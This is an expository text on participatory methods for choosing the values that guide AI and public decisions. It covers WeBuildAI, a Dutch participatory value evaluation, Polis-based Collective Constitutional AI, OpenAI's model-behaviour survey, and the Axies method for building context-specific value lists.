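*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of participants building part of an algorithm rather than only giving advice. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that takes donated food to organisations serving people in need. The charity had to decide which organisation received each donation, and the nearest was often not the neediest. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff took part.

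Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software used these choices to build a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and choose whichever model represented them better. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it stands in each ranking. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. The process required several sessions of work from each person, which is reasonable for a charity's regular partners but a lot to ask of a whole town.

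### Dividing points and giving reasons

Participatory value evaluation (PVE) is a form of online consultation that reaches more people by asking less of each. Participants divide points or a budget among policy options and explain their choices. Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality of about 90,000 people, held a PVE on energy policy in April and May 2020. The municipality wanted to involve citizens and avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable energy projects had met, according to Liscio and colleagues, who later used the data to estimate value preferences.

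The organisers developed six options in consultation with 45 citizens. Then 1,376 participants answered the question "What do you find important for future decisions on energy policy?" by dividing 100 points among the options. They could also write a motivation for each option they had given points to. Four annotators labelled these texts with the values they found. The hybrid method Axies later partly automated this labelling. The table gives each option's average points and its most common label among the five values that Liscio and colleagues analysed.

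| Option | Average points | Most common value in the motivations |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | Leadership (349 mentions) |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 21.72 | Self-determination (305) |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Nature and landscape (269) |
| Storage, as "the battery of the Netherlands" | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness (89) |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness (102) |
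| Become a major national energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness (58) |

The averages add up to only about 93, so participants apparently left some points unspent.

Dividing points forces people to make trade-offs. On an ordinary questionnaire, a resident can strongly agree that energy should be cheap, that the landscape should stay open and that households should decide for themselves. With 100 points to divide, she can give more to one option only by giving less to the others. But she gives her points to policies, so researchers need a further step to work out how she ranks her values.

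The motivations help with that step, though more for some values than for others. Of the 391 mentions of self-determination, 305 were in support of "Inhabitants do it themselves", so someone who saw only the points could have made a fair guess at who cared about it. But annotators found cost-effectiveness between 85 and 102 times for each of five options and 58 times for the sixth, so the same person could have inferred little about who cared about cost-effectiveness.

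However, residents could use the form only to give reasons for supporting options they had given points to. A resident might have given no points to becoming a major energy supplier because she dreaded the turbines. That could have been her strongest view in the whole consultation, but she could mention it only while explaining why she supported another option. A question about why people had rejected an option would have captured such reasons.

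### When only some people explain themselves

Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one motivation. Together they wrote 3,229, an average of about 3.7 each. The other 500 participants (36 per cent) gave no reasons.

Suppose 350 of the 876 writers, or 40 per cent, showed that self-determination mattered most to them. The share among all participants could be anywhere from 25 per cent, if none of the 500 who wrote nothing put it first, to 62 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the texts where in that range the true share lies.

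People may leave the box empty because they are short of time, find writing hard or think their reason is obvious. Some of these causes are probably related to values. For example, someone working two jobs may have less time to write and more reason to worry about the energy bill. The organisers can compare how people who gave reasons and those who didn't divided their points. A large difference would be a warning that the written reasons may not represent everyone, but a small one would be only weak reassurance, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. It would be better to phone a random sample of the people who left the box empty and ask for their reasons.

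A Dutch consultation on Covid-19 that spring used the same method with far more people. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public Participation in Crisis Policymaking*, describe how about 30,000 people advised the government on eight ways of relaxing the lockdown. Participants could compare the estimated effects of each option, including the added pressure on health care, before recommending any.

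Participants supported reopening contact professions such as hairdressing, but advised against relaxing the rules so far that hospitals would become heavily overloaded. They disliked options that would relax the rules for only certain groups, because they wanted the rules to unite the country. Without their explanations, an official might have thought that participants considered those options unsafe. The researchers also estimated from the choices that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among people over 70, a trade-off that few people would state if asked directly.

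If 30,000 participants were chosen at random, chance alone would rarely move a percentage by more than about 0.6 points. But a large sample doesn't correct for the absence of people who never had a real chance to take part, such as those who were seriously ill that week or who don't use the internet. Eighty per cent of participants called PVE a good way to involve citizens in such decisions. That is encouraging, but people who distrust online consultations were probably less likely to be asked.

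### Statements and votes

In a PVE, participants choose among options prepared in advance. Polis, an open online platform, lets participants write much of the content. They see short statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other, which leaves few opportunities to argue.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains how Polis turns votes into opinion groups. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike end up close together. It does this with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which votes differ most. K-means clustering then divides the points on the map into groups around central points. Participants don't have to declare a party or an identity, because the groups come from the voting pattern.

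The software can then look for statements that every group supports. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees and multiplies these probabilities. The result is the *group-aware consensus*, a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose the town's votes produce one group of 700 people and another of 300. In the first group, 95 per cent agree that "The cheapest plan is the best plan", but only 40 per cent of the second group do. The score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Another statement, "Turbines should stand beside the motorway", scores 0.58 because 78 per cent of the first group and 74 per cent of the second agree with it. The first statement has slightly more supporters overall, 785 against 768, but the second scores much higher because a large majority of each group supports it.

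This protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. Suppose 5 per cent of residents use wheelchairs, and they are spread evenly across two groups because half of the statements don't especially concern them. If they all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, it scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which looks like near-perfect consensus. Scores also depend on how many groups the software finds, since 80 per cent support in every group gives 0.64 with two groups but 0.41 with four.

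Polis also lets participants agree with every statement without choosing between them. Residents could approve of low bills, an open landscape and control over their own homes. All three statements would get high scores, and the council would know what people like but not how they rank those things. Participants also don't have to explain their votes, and they can't test one another's reasons because Polis doesn't allow replies. Researchers have tried to add that kind of reflection with the moral graph, which records which values people come to find wiser, and the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups to discuss.

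### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write principles for a language model. The method, which Huang and colleagues call Collective Constitutional AI, builds on Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a model judges pairs of answers against them. Developers then use these judgements instead of human ratings to train the model to be harmless.

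A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers left out people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with anyone, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter probably excluded a large part of the public that the constitution was meant to represent.

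The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That is sensible if the only aim is to train the model, but it also meant that participants could not vote on a question about what such a system should be able to do.

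The organisers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This set the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They matched the number of ideas to make training and comparison easier, and say there was no true reference point for it. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

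About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Participants mostly agreed with one another. For the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The voting format may have contributed to this agreement, since few people vote against a value like honesty when supporting it involves no trade-off.

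The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model, 72.4 for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question omits the information needed to answer it. Disability was among the categories that improved most, which fits the new principle, though the experiment didn't test whether that principle caused the change.

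On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans than the standard model's were, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. If they are right, following what people want from an AI made the model's answers less like people's own. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

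Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harm, the standard model scored 22 and the public model 0, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The paper labels this score harmlessness in its text but harmfulness in its table, so readers can't tell from the score alone which model raters thought was safer.

None of these tests measured whether the model follows its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *C3AI* (February 2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. In its own tests, models followed principles about what to avoid quite well but struggled with principles about what to do. More than half of the principles in the public constitution were about what to do. So a model may fail to learn some of what the public wants, even when it is trained on a careful record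 of it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the exercise as a step towards more democratic alignment, but objects that it is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The consensus score addresses part of this objection because it prevents a large group from outvoting another large group that strongly disagrees, but it doesn't help the wheelchair users in the earlier example. The paper also stresses an advantage of Constitutional AI, that anyone can read the principles and argue about them. This is much harder with thousands of individual ratings.

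### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI started from examples of behaviour rather than general statements. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which informed some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models.

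Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. This avoids the difficulty of asking people to judge a long policy document. Many people have no opinion about a general rule on political speech until they see two answers to a question about an election.

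OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time on average. Agreement was high on topics such as honesty and fairness. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

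It is hard to tell whether the 80 per cent figure is high without knowing how often participants agreed with each other, because a single ranking can't match everybody if they disagree. The model that did the ranking had also learned from human preferences during its earlier training, so some of its agreement with participants may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably affected how the model interpreted the document.

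OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. However, a researcher couldn't read the responses this closely in a survey of a million people.

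OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, and also considered safety policy, existing product plans and risks that individual examples don't reveal. For instance, one persuasive political message may look harmless to a participant, but a system that sends millions of them could manipulate an election. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred some and rejected others. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

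OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's repost of the results, lists new wording on political content among the adopted changes. The proposals OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences, and erotica for adults. LLMBase gives the same account, but it is not independent confirmation because both rely on OpenAI's announcement.

Less than two months later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The survey may have encouraged that decision, but participants had no control over whether the company set their proposal aside or later announced a similar policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in further public feedback of this kind.

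### Choosing a method

The table compares five of these exercises. The figures describe particular studies, and another workshop or survey could ask more or less of people.

| Exercise | Participants | What each person did | What the organisers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia workshops (Enni and colleagues) | 4 at each | Corrected real answers and debated rules | Five values and twelve rules, with reasons |
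| Research-assistant workshops (Arzberger and colleagues) | 12 | Kept a diary, then spent about three hours in a group | Values at risk and ideas for new controls |
| Súdwest-Fryslân PVE (Liscio and colleagues) | 1,376 | Divided 100 points and could explain why | Trade-offs among six options and 3,229 reasons |
| Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | 1,002 | Voted on statements and could add some | Levels of agreement on 275 statements |
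| Model behaviour survey (OpenAI) | About 1,000 | Ranked answers to 5–20 prompts and explained why | Rankings and reasons for specific cases |

If the council doesn't yet know which values are at stake, it should begin with workshops or interviews. A vote on statements can then show whether other residents share a concern raised there. To learn how people rank their concerns, the council needs a method that makes them give something up, such as a participatory value evaluation (PVE). Súdwest-Fryslân similarly worked with 45 citizens before opening the consultation to everyone.

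The survey of answers is best for finding out how people apply a rule. If the council already had a draft of its energy agent, residents could compare four replies to a neighbour's complaint about noise. But OpenAI's participants did not have to weigh one principle against another when they judged answers, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Neither exercise therefore shows how much of one value people would give up for another.

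The organisers affect all of these results when they pick the prompts, write the first statements or decide which answers will provoke the editors. Publishing these choices lets others check them. Huang and colleagues released their data and analysis code, and OpenAI released its dataset, so another researcher could try a different consensus threshold or look for groups whose views the averages hide.

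### Influence without power

Some critics think such exercises mainly make an organisation's decisions look legitimate. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data, for instance, participate as workers, even if they never learn what the system is for. Participation as justice would require a lasting relationship in which communities share power over the project.

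In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) place projects on a scale that runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the system. They found that most current projects were near the consulting end. Ajmani and colleagues propose a ladder on which people must first be informed, then consent, and finally be able to shape the outcome. They cite a review by Corbett and co-authors that found projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

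WeBuildAI largely avoids this criticism. Participants chose the models that voted on their behalf, and they also had a say in how much weight each group's votes should get. This let them influence the rule for combining their views, which organisers usually set themselves. The charity still ran the service and could have stopped using the algorithm.

The encyclopedia's editors had less control than the twelve rules might suggest. Enni and colleagues acknowledge that management owns the project and can override the standard without asking the editors, who "were given influence in the design process", but not power over it. Management puts more weight than the editors do on reaching young and less educated readers, so their priorities conflict. Enni and colleagues suggest making the editors co-owners of the project and requiring a formal editorial process before anyone can set the standard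 aside. But readers took no part in the workshops, and giving editors a veto could make it harder to meet readers' needs.

Arzberger and colleagues' participants were free to propose anything, including a map showing which part of the world an answer drew on and a daily limit on use. However, they were designing for an imagined product, and the companies whose models they used had no obligation to build any of it.

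In Súdwest-Fryslân, citizens helped develop the options and then advised on them, but the municipality made the decision. It wanted to avoid public resistance, which is some reason for suspicion, because an authority can reduce resistance either by changing its plan or by making the same plan easier to accept. Still, it would be hard to defend giving the 1,376 participants the final say, since they were unelected and made up about 1.5 per cent of the population. Residents can vote the council out if it ignores good advice.

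People who use a company's model have no such vote. The participants in the public constitution largely determined the principles of an experimental model, which is more than consultation usually achieves, but Anthropic didn't adopt that constitution for its commercial products. According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In OpenAI's exercise, the company selected the prompts, decided which proposals to accept, and was more reluctant to change the highest-ranking rules in its hierarchy.

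These exercises can still be worthwhile for the people who took part. A principle on disability rights may improve many conversations, and a company could reject a popular proposal for reasons that participants never had to consider. The criticism is strongest when an organisation claims public backing for decisions that the public could not have changed. A council or company can partly guard against this by stating, before it collects answers, which decisions are open and what result would change them. It can then show participants how it interprets their answers before acting on them, and give reasons for each proposal it rejects.

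## Drawing up the list of relevant values

Once the council has collected the choices and reasons, it needs a list of the values the residents appeal to. It can use a general list, such as Schwartz's, or have people draw up a list specific to the context from what the residents wrote.

### General or context-specific values

The main advantage of a general list is that it allows comparison. If several towns measure security and universalism the same way, a province can compare their residents' values, and a town can compare its residents' values before and after the turbines go up. That is very hard if each town invents its own list. A general list is also ready to use, since psychologists have spent decades refining it.

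Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) argue in *What values should an agent align with?* that concrete decisions need values more specific to the decision. On social media, for example, privacy can mean control over who collects and passes on one's information, while physical health is mostly irrelevant. For energy policy, they would rather ask people to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. They expect people to find the first choice easier and officials to find the answer more useful. This seems right for the town, because knowing that a resident puts self-direction above security would give the council very little help in deciding where to build turbines.

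A researcher comparing regions or generations should use a general list of values, while a council with one decision to make should usually use a context-specific one. The drawback of context-specific lists is that somebody has to make a new one for each decision.

### How Axies builds a list

Axies, named after the Greek word for values, is a method for drawing up a list of relevant values from a large collection of opinions. Liscio and co-authors introduced it in 2021 and compared its results with Schwartz's values the following year. Software selects opinions for a small group of annotators to read, and they name the values behind them. The annotators judge what each person cares about, which is easier than deciding directly which values matter in a field such as energy policy.

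The opinions came from the two Dutch consultations of spring 2020, on Covid-19 rules and on energy in Súdwest-Fryslân. After cleaning, 59,461 Covid opinions and 3,221 energy opinions remained. Not all the annotators were fluent in Dutch, so the researchers had software translate the texts into English.

Nobody can read 59,461 opinions in an afternoon. Axies therefore uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each opinion into a vector, a row of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Each value an annotator adds gets a vector too. The software adds up the vectors of the value's name *n* and its keywords *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, then scales the sum to length 1:

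*M*(*v*) = (*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)) / ‖*M*(*n*) + *M*(*k*₁) + … + *M*(*k*ₘ)‖

The distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way and grows as they diverge.

The software picks each new opinion by *farthest-first traversal*. For every unread opinion, it finds the distance to the nearest opinion that anyone in the group has seen or value on this annotator's own list, whichever is closer. It then shows the opinion with the largest distance.

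Suppose an annotator has read "Choose whichever plan costs least" and added the value *low cost*. Four opinions remain, with invented distances.

| Unread opinion | Distance to nearest item covered | Distance after the next opinion |
|---|---|---|
| "Turbines would spoil the view of the lake" | 0.70 | now read |
| "Solar fields are ugly too" | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| "I decide what goes on my roof" | 0.60 | 0.55 |
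| "My energy bill is already too high" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The software shows the opinion about the lake, and the annotator adds *landscape*. The complaint about solar fields is only 0.15 from this value, so it drops down the order. The opinion about the roof comes next, although it started out closer than the one about solar fields. The annotator has now seen three different concerns in three opinions, and the complaint about the bill can be shown later.

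After reading each opinion, the annotator can add a value with a name and keywords, change an existing one, or move on. The opinion does not have to name the value. One participant in the Covid consultation wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona", which an annotator might record as mental health. The software suggests five related words as keywords. It also charts what the annotator did after each opinion, and she stops when a long run of new opinions has led to no changes in the list. If a value still seems vague, she can ask the software for more opinions close to it.

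The annotators then meet to merge their lists. With 40 values between them, there are 780 possible pairs, so the software shows the most similar pair first. Whoever added each value explains it, and the group merges the two, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them alone, in which case the software doesn't show that pair again.

Finally, the group checks each value against Schwartz's features of a value, except the requirement that a value hold across contexts. They also write a *defining goal*, which states what someone who holds the value wants in this context. For economic prosperity in the Covid consultation, the goal was "Being able to pay and afford what you need". Without it, "economic prosperity" could also mean wanting the national economy to grow.

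### The lists that two groups made

Six researchers who worked on values (four graduate students and two postdocs) tried the method in two groups of three. Both groups made a list for each consultation. Individual exploration took about 70 minutes on average, and merging took 105 to 120 minutes. Each list therefore took roughly nine hours of work across the three members, and a council could easily put in that much time.

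The individual lists differed a lot. Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), reports that one annotator found 6 values in the energy opinions while another in the same group found 19. Merging the lists reduced the first group's energy values from 40 to 14 and the second group's from 37 to 13.

The first group's energy list included landscape preservation, energy independence, distributional justice, regional benefits, distrust and "planning for rainy days". The second group's included nature and landscape, freedom, fairness, technical reliability and free market economy. Some of these are the same value under different names. For example, planning for rainy days and technical reliability both concern being ready for unforeseen circumstances. Sometimes one group split a value that the other had kept whole, so "fairness" in the second list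 corresponded to both equal opportunities and regional benefits in the first.

To compare the lists more systematically, Liscio and colleagues had crowd workers label the same 100 opinions with each. They measured the overlap between two values by dividing the number of opinions that received both labels by the number that received at least one. Every value on one list overlapped with at least one value on the other, and they conclude that the lists are consistent, though not identical. This is a low bar, because if workers applied each of two values to 20 opinions and only one opinion received both, the overlap of 1/39, or about 0.03, would still count. They did no statistical test here and say that a better-designed study needs to confirm the finding.

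### Comparing Axies with Schwartz's list

Two further experiments compared the four lists with Schwartz's ten values. In one, two people rated from 1 to 5 how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They were graduate students with a background in technology and policy, though the researchers call them policy experts. They didn't know which list a value came from.

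For both decisions, the values made for the context were preferred to Schwartz's general values. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* reports the size of this effect as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a context-specific value outscores one of Schwartz's, minus the chance of the reverse. For the energy decision it was 0.92, so the energy values scored higher in nearly every comparison. For the Covid decision it was smaller, at 0.66, probably because the pandemic affected so many parts of life that general values were more relevant to it.

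Some values also scored below 3 for the decision they were meant for: representation, technological innovation and equal opportunities for energy, and "control" for Covid. "Control" scored above 3 for energy. The researchers think the low-scoring values were worded too broadly.

The other experiment used the 72 of 115 crowd workers who passed attention checks. They rated how clear each value was and then labelled opinions. Three workers applied each list to each opinion. The table shows the clarity ratings and the agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The clarity ratings and the kappas for single values come from Liscio, and the averages count every value on a list equally.

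| List and opinions | Values | Mean clarity (1–5) | Average kappa | Highest kappa | Lowest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, group 1 | 11 | 4.47 | 0.13 | Economic prosperity, 0.53 | Control, −0.08 |
| Covid, group 2 | 9 | 4.34 | 0.25 | Economic security, 0.63 | Conformity, −0.02 |
| Energy, group 1 | 14 | 3.95 | 0.16 | Landscape preservation, 0.63 | Regional benefits, −0.04 |
| Energy, group 2 | 13 | 4.29 | 0.23 | Freedom, 0.34 | Initiative and local benefit, 0.08 |
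| Schwartz, Covid opinions | 10 | 4.58 | 0.06 | Benevolence, 0.18 | Conformity, −0.06 |
| Schwartz, energy opinions | 10 | 4.58 | 0.10 | Power, 0.23 | Achievement, −0.05 |

People found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values but had more trouble applying them. A worker can understand "benevolence" and still not know whether a comment about shared solar panels expresses it. The least clear energy value was "distrust". The first group had defined it as the view that governments and large companies shouldn't solve citizens' problems for them, a meaning few people would guess from the name.

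Workers also found context-specific values in the opinions more often than they found Schwartz's values. On the 100 energy opinions, they recorded 149 and 183 labels with the two energy lists, compared with 90 with Schwartz's list. Longer lists give workers more chances to apply a label, but length can't fully explain the difference, because the second Covid list had only nine values and still produced 172 labels, compared with 113 for Schwartz's.

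Agreement was low for every list, however. Even the better energy list averaged 0.23, which is far too low to base a decision on the labels. Liscio and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the task for untrained workers, and some values appeared too rarely for a reliable figure. Agreement was higher for economic security, landscape preservation and mental health (0.51), which have vocabularies of their own, than for autonomy (0.01 and −0.07 on the two Covid lists), which can lie behind almost any complaint. The workers may have agreed mostly on what an opinion was about, which is easier than agreeing on why it mattered to the person who wrote it.

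Liscio defended the proposition, among others in his thesis, that decision-support systems require context-specific values. The experiments support a weaker claim, that people apply such values somewhat more consistently to opinions from the same consultation. The lists had an advantage because the test opinions came from the collections that the annotators had used to make them. Testing them this way is reasonable for a tool meant for one decision, but it doesn't show that Súdwest-Fryslân's list would suit another town.

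### Who made the lists, and what the software added

The annotators and the two raters were all highly educated, aged between 20 and 35, and living in the Netherlands. Most of the crowd workers were European. Liscio warns that this could bring Western values and biases into the results, and that annotators with other backgrounds might reach different conclusions. Two similar groups can produce consistent lists because they notice and overlook the same things.

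The residents contributed only through their texts, so a resident who left the comment box empty contributed nothing. None of them saw the lists or could object that "distrust" misrepresented what they had written. A council could easily improve on this by showing a draft list to a few dozen participants and asking which of their concerns are missing.

Nobody knows how much the software helps, either. The researchers left it to future work to compare Axies with a version without its AI parts, in which annotators would read opinions in random order. There is a good case for choosing opinions carefully. If each annotator reads one opinion a minute, a group of three reads about 207 Covid opinions in 69 minutes, a third of one per cent of the collection. A concern found in one opinion in 1,000 would appear about 59 times in the whole collection, but a random sample of 207 would have only about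 a 19 per cent chance of including it.

Farthest-first selection should improve those odds when people express a rare concern in unusual words, but it may not help when they use familiar ones. For example, the model may treat "I want solar panels so that I can pay my bills" and "I want solar panels so that nobody can cut me off" as similar, and the second could then be shown late. The method will also tend to show jokes and garbled translations early, since they resemble nothing else.

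### Value Sensitive Design

Designers were listing values long before they had software to help. Value Sensitive Design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a set of methods for considering human values throughout the design of a technology. Designers using it consider both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by it. For the energy plan, the indirect stakeholders would include residents of the village across the municipal boundary.

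The framework provides a general list of values that often matter in technology, including privacy, autonomy, trust and informed consent. Designers use several exercises to find out how these values apply. *Value scenarios* are short stories about what might happen if a technology became widely used, including its effects on people who never chose it. *Envisioning Cards* prompt a design team to think about neglected stakeholders and long-term consequences. Designers use the *value dams and flows* method to identify features that even a small number of stakeholders strongly oppose (dams) and features that many would welcome (flows). Identifying dams can protect a small group, such as the 200 neighbours of a wind farm, whose objections would be lost in an average rating.

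Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that starting from a list encourages designers to look for the values they already expect. They argued that designers should first find out what matters in people's lives. Pommeranz and colleagues added in *Elicitation of Situated Values* (2012) that abstract values need to be given a meaning in each context and that most people need prompting to reflect.

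Liscio and colleagues present Axies as filling these last two gaps, since opinions supply both the context and the prompt. But Axies prompts the annotators to reflect, not the residents who gave the opinions. Value Sensitive Design can involve stakeholders directly and consider harms nobody has experienced yet, while a collection of opinions is better for finding out what thousands of people already say. The two methods are easy to combine, for instance by running Axies first and then using value scenarios in a workshop with people who live near the proposed site.

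### Lists made with language models

A language model can read every comment in a consultation, not just a sample. It can also propose values without any comments. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties at stake in about 31,000 situations that people had described. Lying to spare a friend's feelings, for example, sets honesty against friendship. The dataset contained about 218,000 entries, and human annotators judged 91 per cent of them high quality.

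That is impressive for a model from 2023, but the figure mainly shows that the entries were sensible. Missing values are much harder to notice than wrong ones. The entries also come from a model trained on a huge amount of text, so they describe what could matter in a situation, not what any particular people said. A council could use such a list to prepare questions for a workshop, but it would still need residents' answers.

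*Values in the Wild* (Anthropic, 2025) catalogues 3,307 values that the company's Claude models expressed in real conversations, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. The study began with about 700,000 conversations and kept the roughly 308,000 that involved more than factual questions. A Claude model then extracted the values and helped sort them into a hierarchy. The study also extracted the values that users expressed and examined how often Claude echoed them, but the main catalogue covers only Claude's. Using it as a list of human values would therefore align an agent with Claude's values.

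The same technique could work on residents' comments. A model would name the values in each comment, group similar names and suggest a label for each group. But a list of 3,307 values is too long for finding out priorities, since it contains nearly 5.5 million pairs to compare. The hierarchy's top level has only five categories, including practical, social and protective values, and these categories are even broader than Schwartz's. Someone has to choose a level of detail between these extremes for the town's list, based on which differences between values could change the energy plan.

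If the same model finds the values and judges the result, it may miss the same things both times. Anthropic acknowledged that relying on Claude to categorise values might have biased the results towards Claude's own principles. Annotators could provide an independent check by listing the values they find in a sample before seeing the model's list.

### Overlaps, omissions and narrow contexts

A list can contain values that people can't tell apart. In the crowd experiment, workers rated how distinguishable the values in each pair were. The average rating was below 3 out of 5 for 22.5 per cent of the pairs of energy values and 11.1 per cent of Schwartz's pairs, although the overall difference between the lists was not statistically significant. Some overlap is normal, as between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle.

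Overlapping values can distort the results when residents' choices are counted. Suppose 45 of 100 residents care most about fairness and 30 about landscape. Fairness comes first if it is a single value on the list, but landscape comes first if the list splits fairness into distributional justice, equal opportunities and regional benefits, and 15 residents choose each. Merging all similar values could hide disagreements, because residents who want equal bills may support a different plan from those who want extra money for the region. Two values should stay separate if a resident could reasonably rank one high and the other low. The council should then check whether its results change when it counts them together.

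A list can also leave out common values. Neither of the two energy lists has a value named after cost, although annotators found cost-effectiveness hundreds of times in reasons from the same consultation. The groups may have meant another value, such as effectiveness, to include cost, but a resident who saw only the names couldn't know that.

Minority values are more likely to be missed. An annotator may never see the few comments that mention one, or the group may merge it with a more common value when combining its lists. In the invented town, residents who depend on electric medical equipment might care most about never losing power. If the annotators put their comments under "technical reliability", next to complaints about old cables, the list won't show how much is at stake for them. Interviewing groups that are likely to have unusual needs is a better safeguard than reading more comments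 at random.

A general list such as Schwartz's is useful as a check on the context-specific ones. In the labelled energy opinions, tradition had almost no overlap with any value on either context-specific list. Perhaps residents rarely appealed to it, or perhaps neither list included a value that covered it. Someone could go through Schwartz's values one by one, look for comments that fit each, and ask farming families in particular about any that seem to be missing.

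Finally, the context itself may be too narrow. Somebody has to define it before Axies starts, which Liscio and colleagues describe as a significant challenge. They point out that their Covid lists reflect the opinions of the country's residents and may not be adequate for health-care workers, who had other concerns. The questions in a consultation also narrow the context. Súdwest-Fryslân's residents gave reasons for supporting six energy policies, so a list based on those reasons might contain little about, say, noise at night.

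The danger of leaving out a relevant value is greatest when an agent takes on new tasks. A council with a good list of values for choosing between turbines and panels may later let the same agent advise on which homes to insulate first. Privacy could then matter a great deal, because the agent would need to know who lives in each house and how much energy they use. Residents had no reason to mention privacy when the council asked them about turbines, so the council would have to ask them again.

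## Detecting values in arguments and other text

Once the council has a list of values, someone has to record which ones each comment appeals to, a task called value detection. In Súdwest-Fryslân, four annotators did this by hand for 3,229 written reasons, which is manageable for one consultation. The Dutch Covid consultation produced about 18 times as many opinions, and few organisers could pay people to label them all, so researchers have tried to automate the task.

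### One argument, labelled by hand

Much of this research uses arguments with three parts. The *conclusion* is the claim under discussion, the *stance* is whether the argument supports or opposes that claim, and the *premise* gives the reason. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues include this example from an online platform where citizens debated the future of Europe:

- **Conclusion:** We need a better migration policy.
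- **Stance:** In favour.
- **Premise:** It is useless to discuss what happened between Africa and Europe in the past. The slaves and their owners died long ago, and nobody can blame the grandchildren.
- **Value:** Universalism: concern.

The premise doesn't mention justice or fairness, so to label it, a reader has to ask why blaming the grandchildren would be wrong. The likely answer is that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what their ancestors did. Being just is one of the specific values under "universalism: concern".

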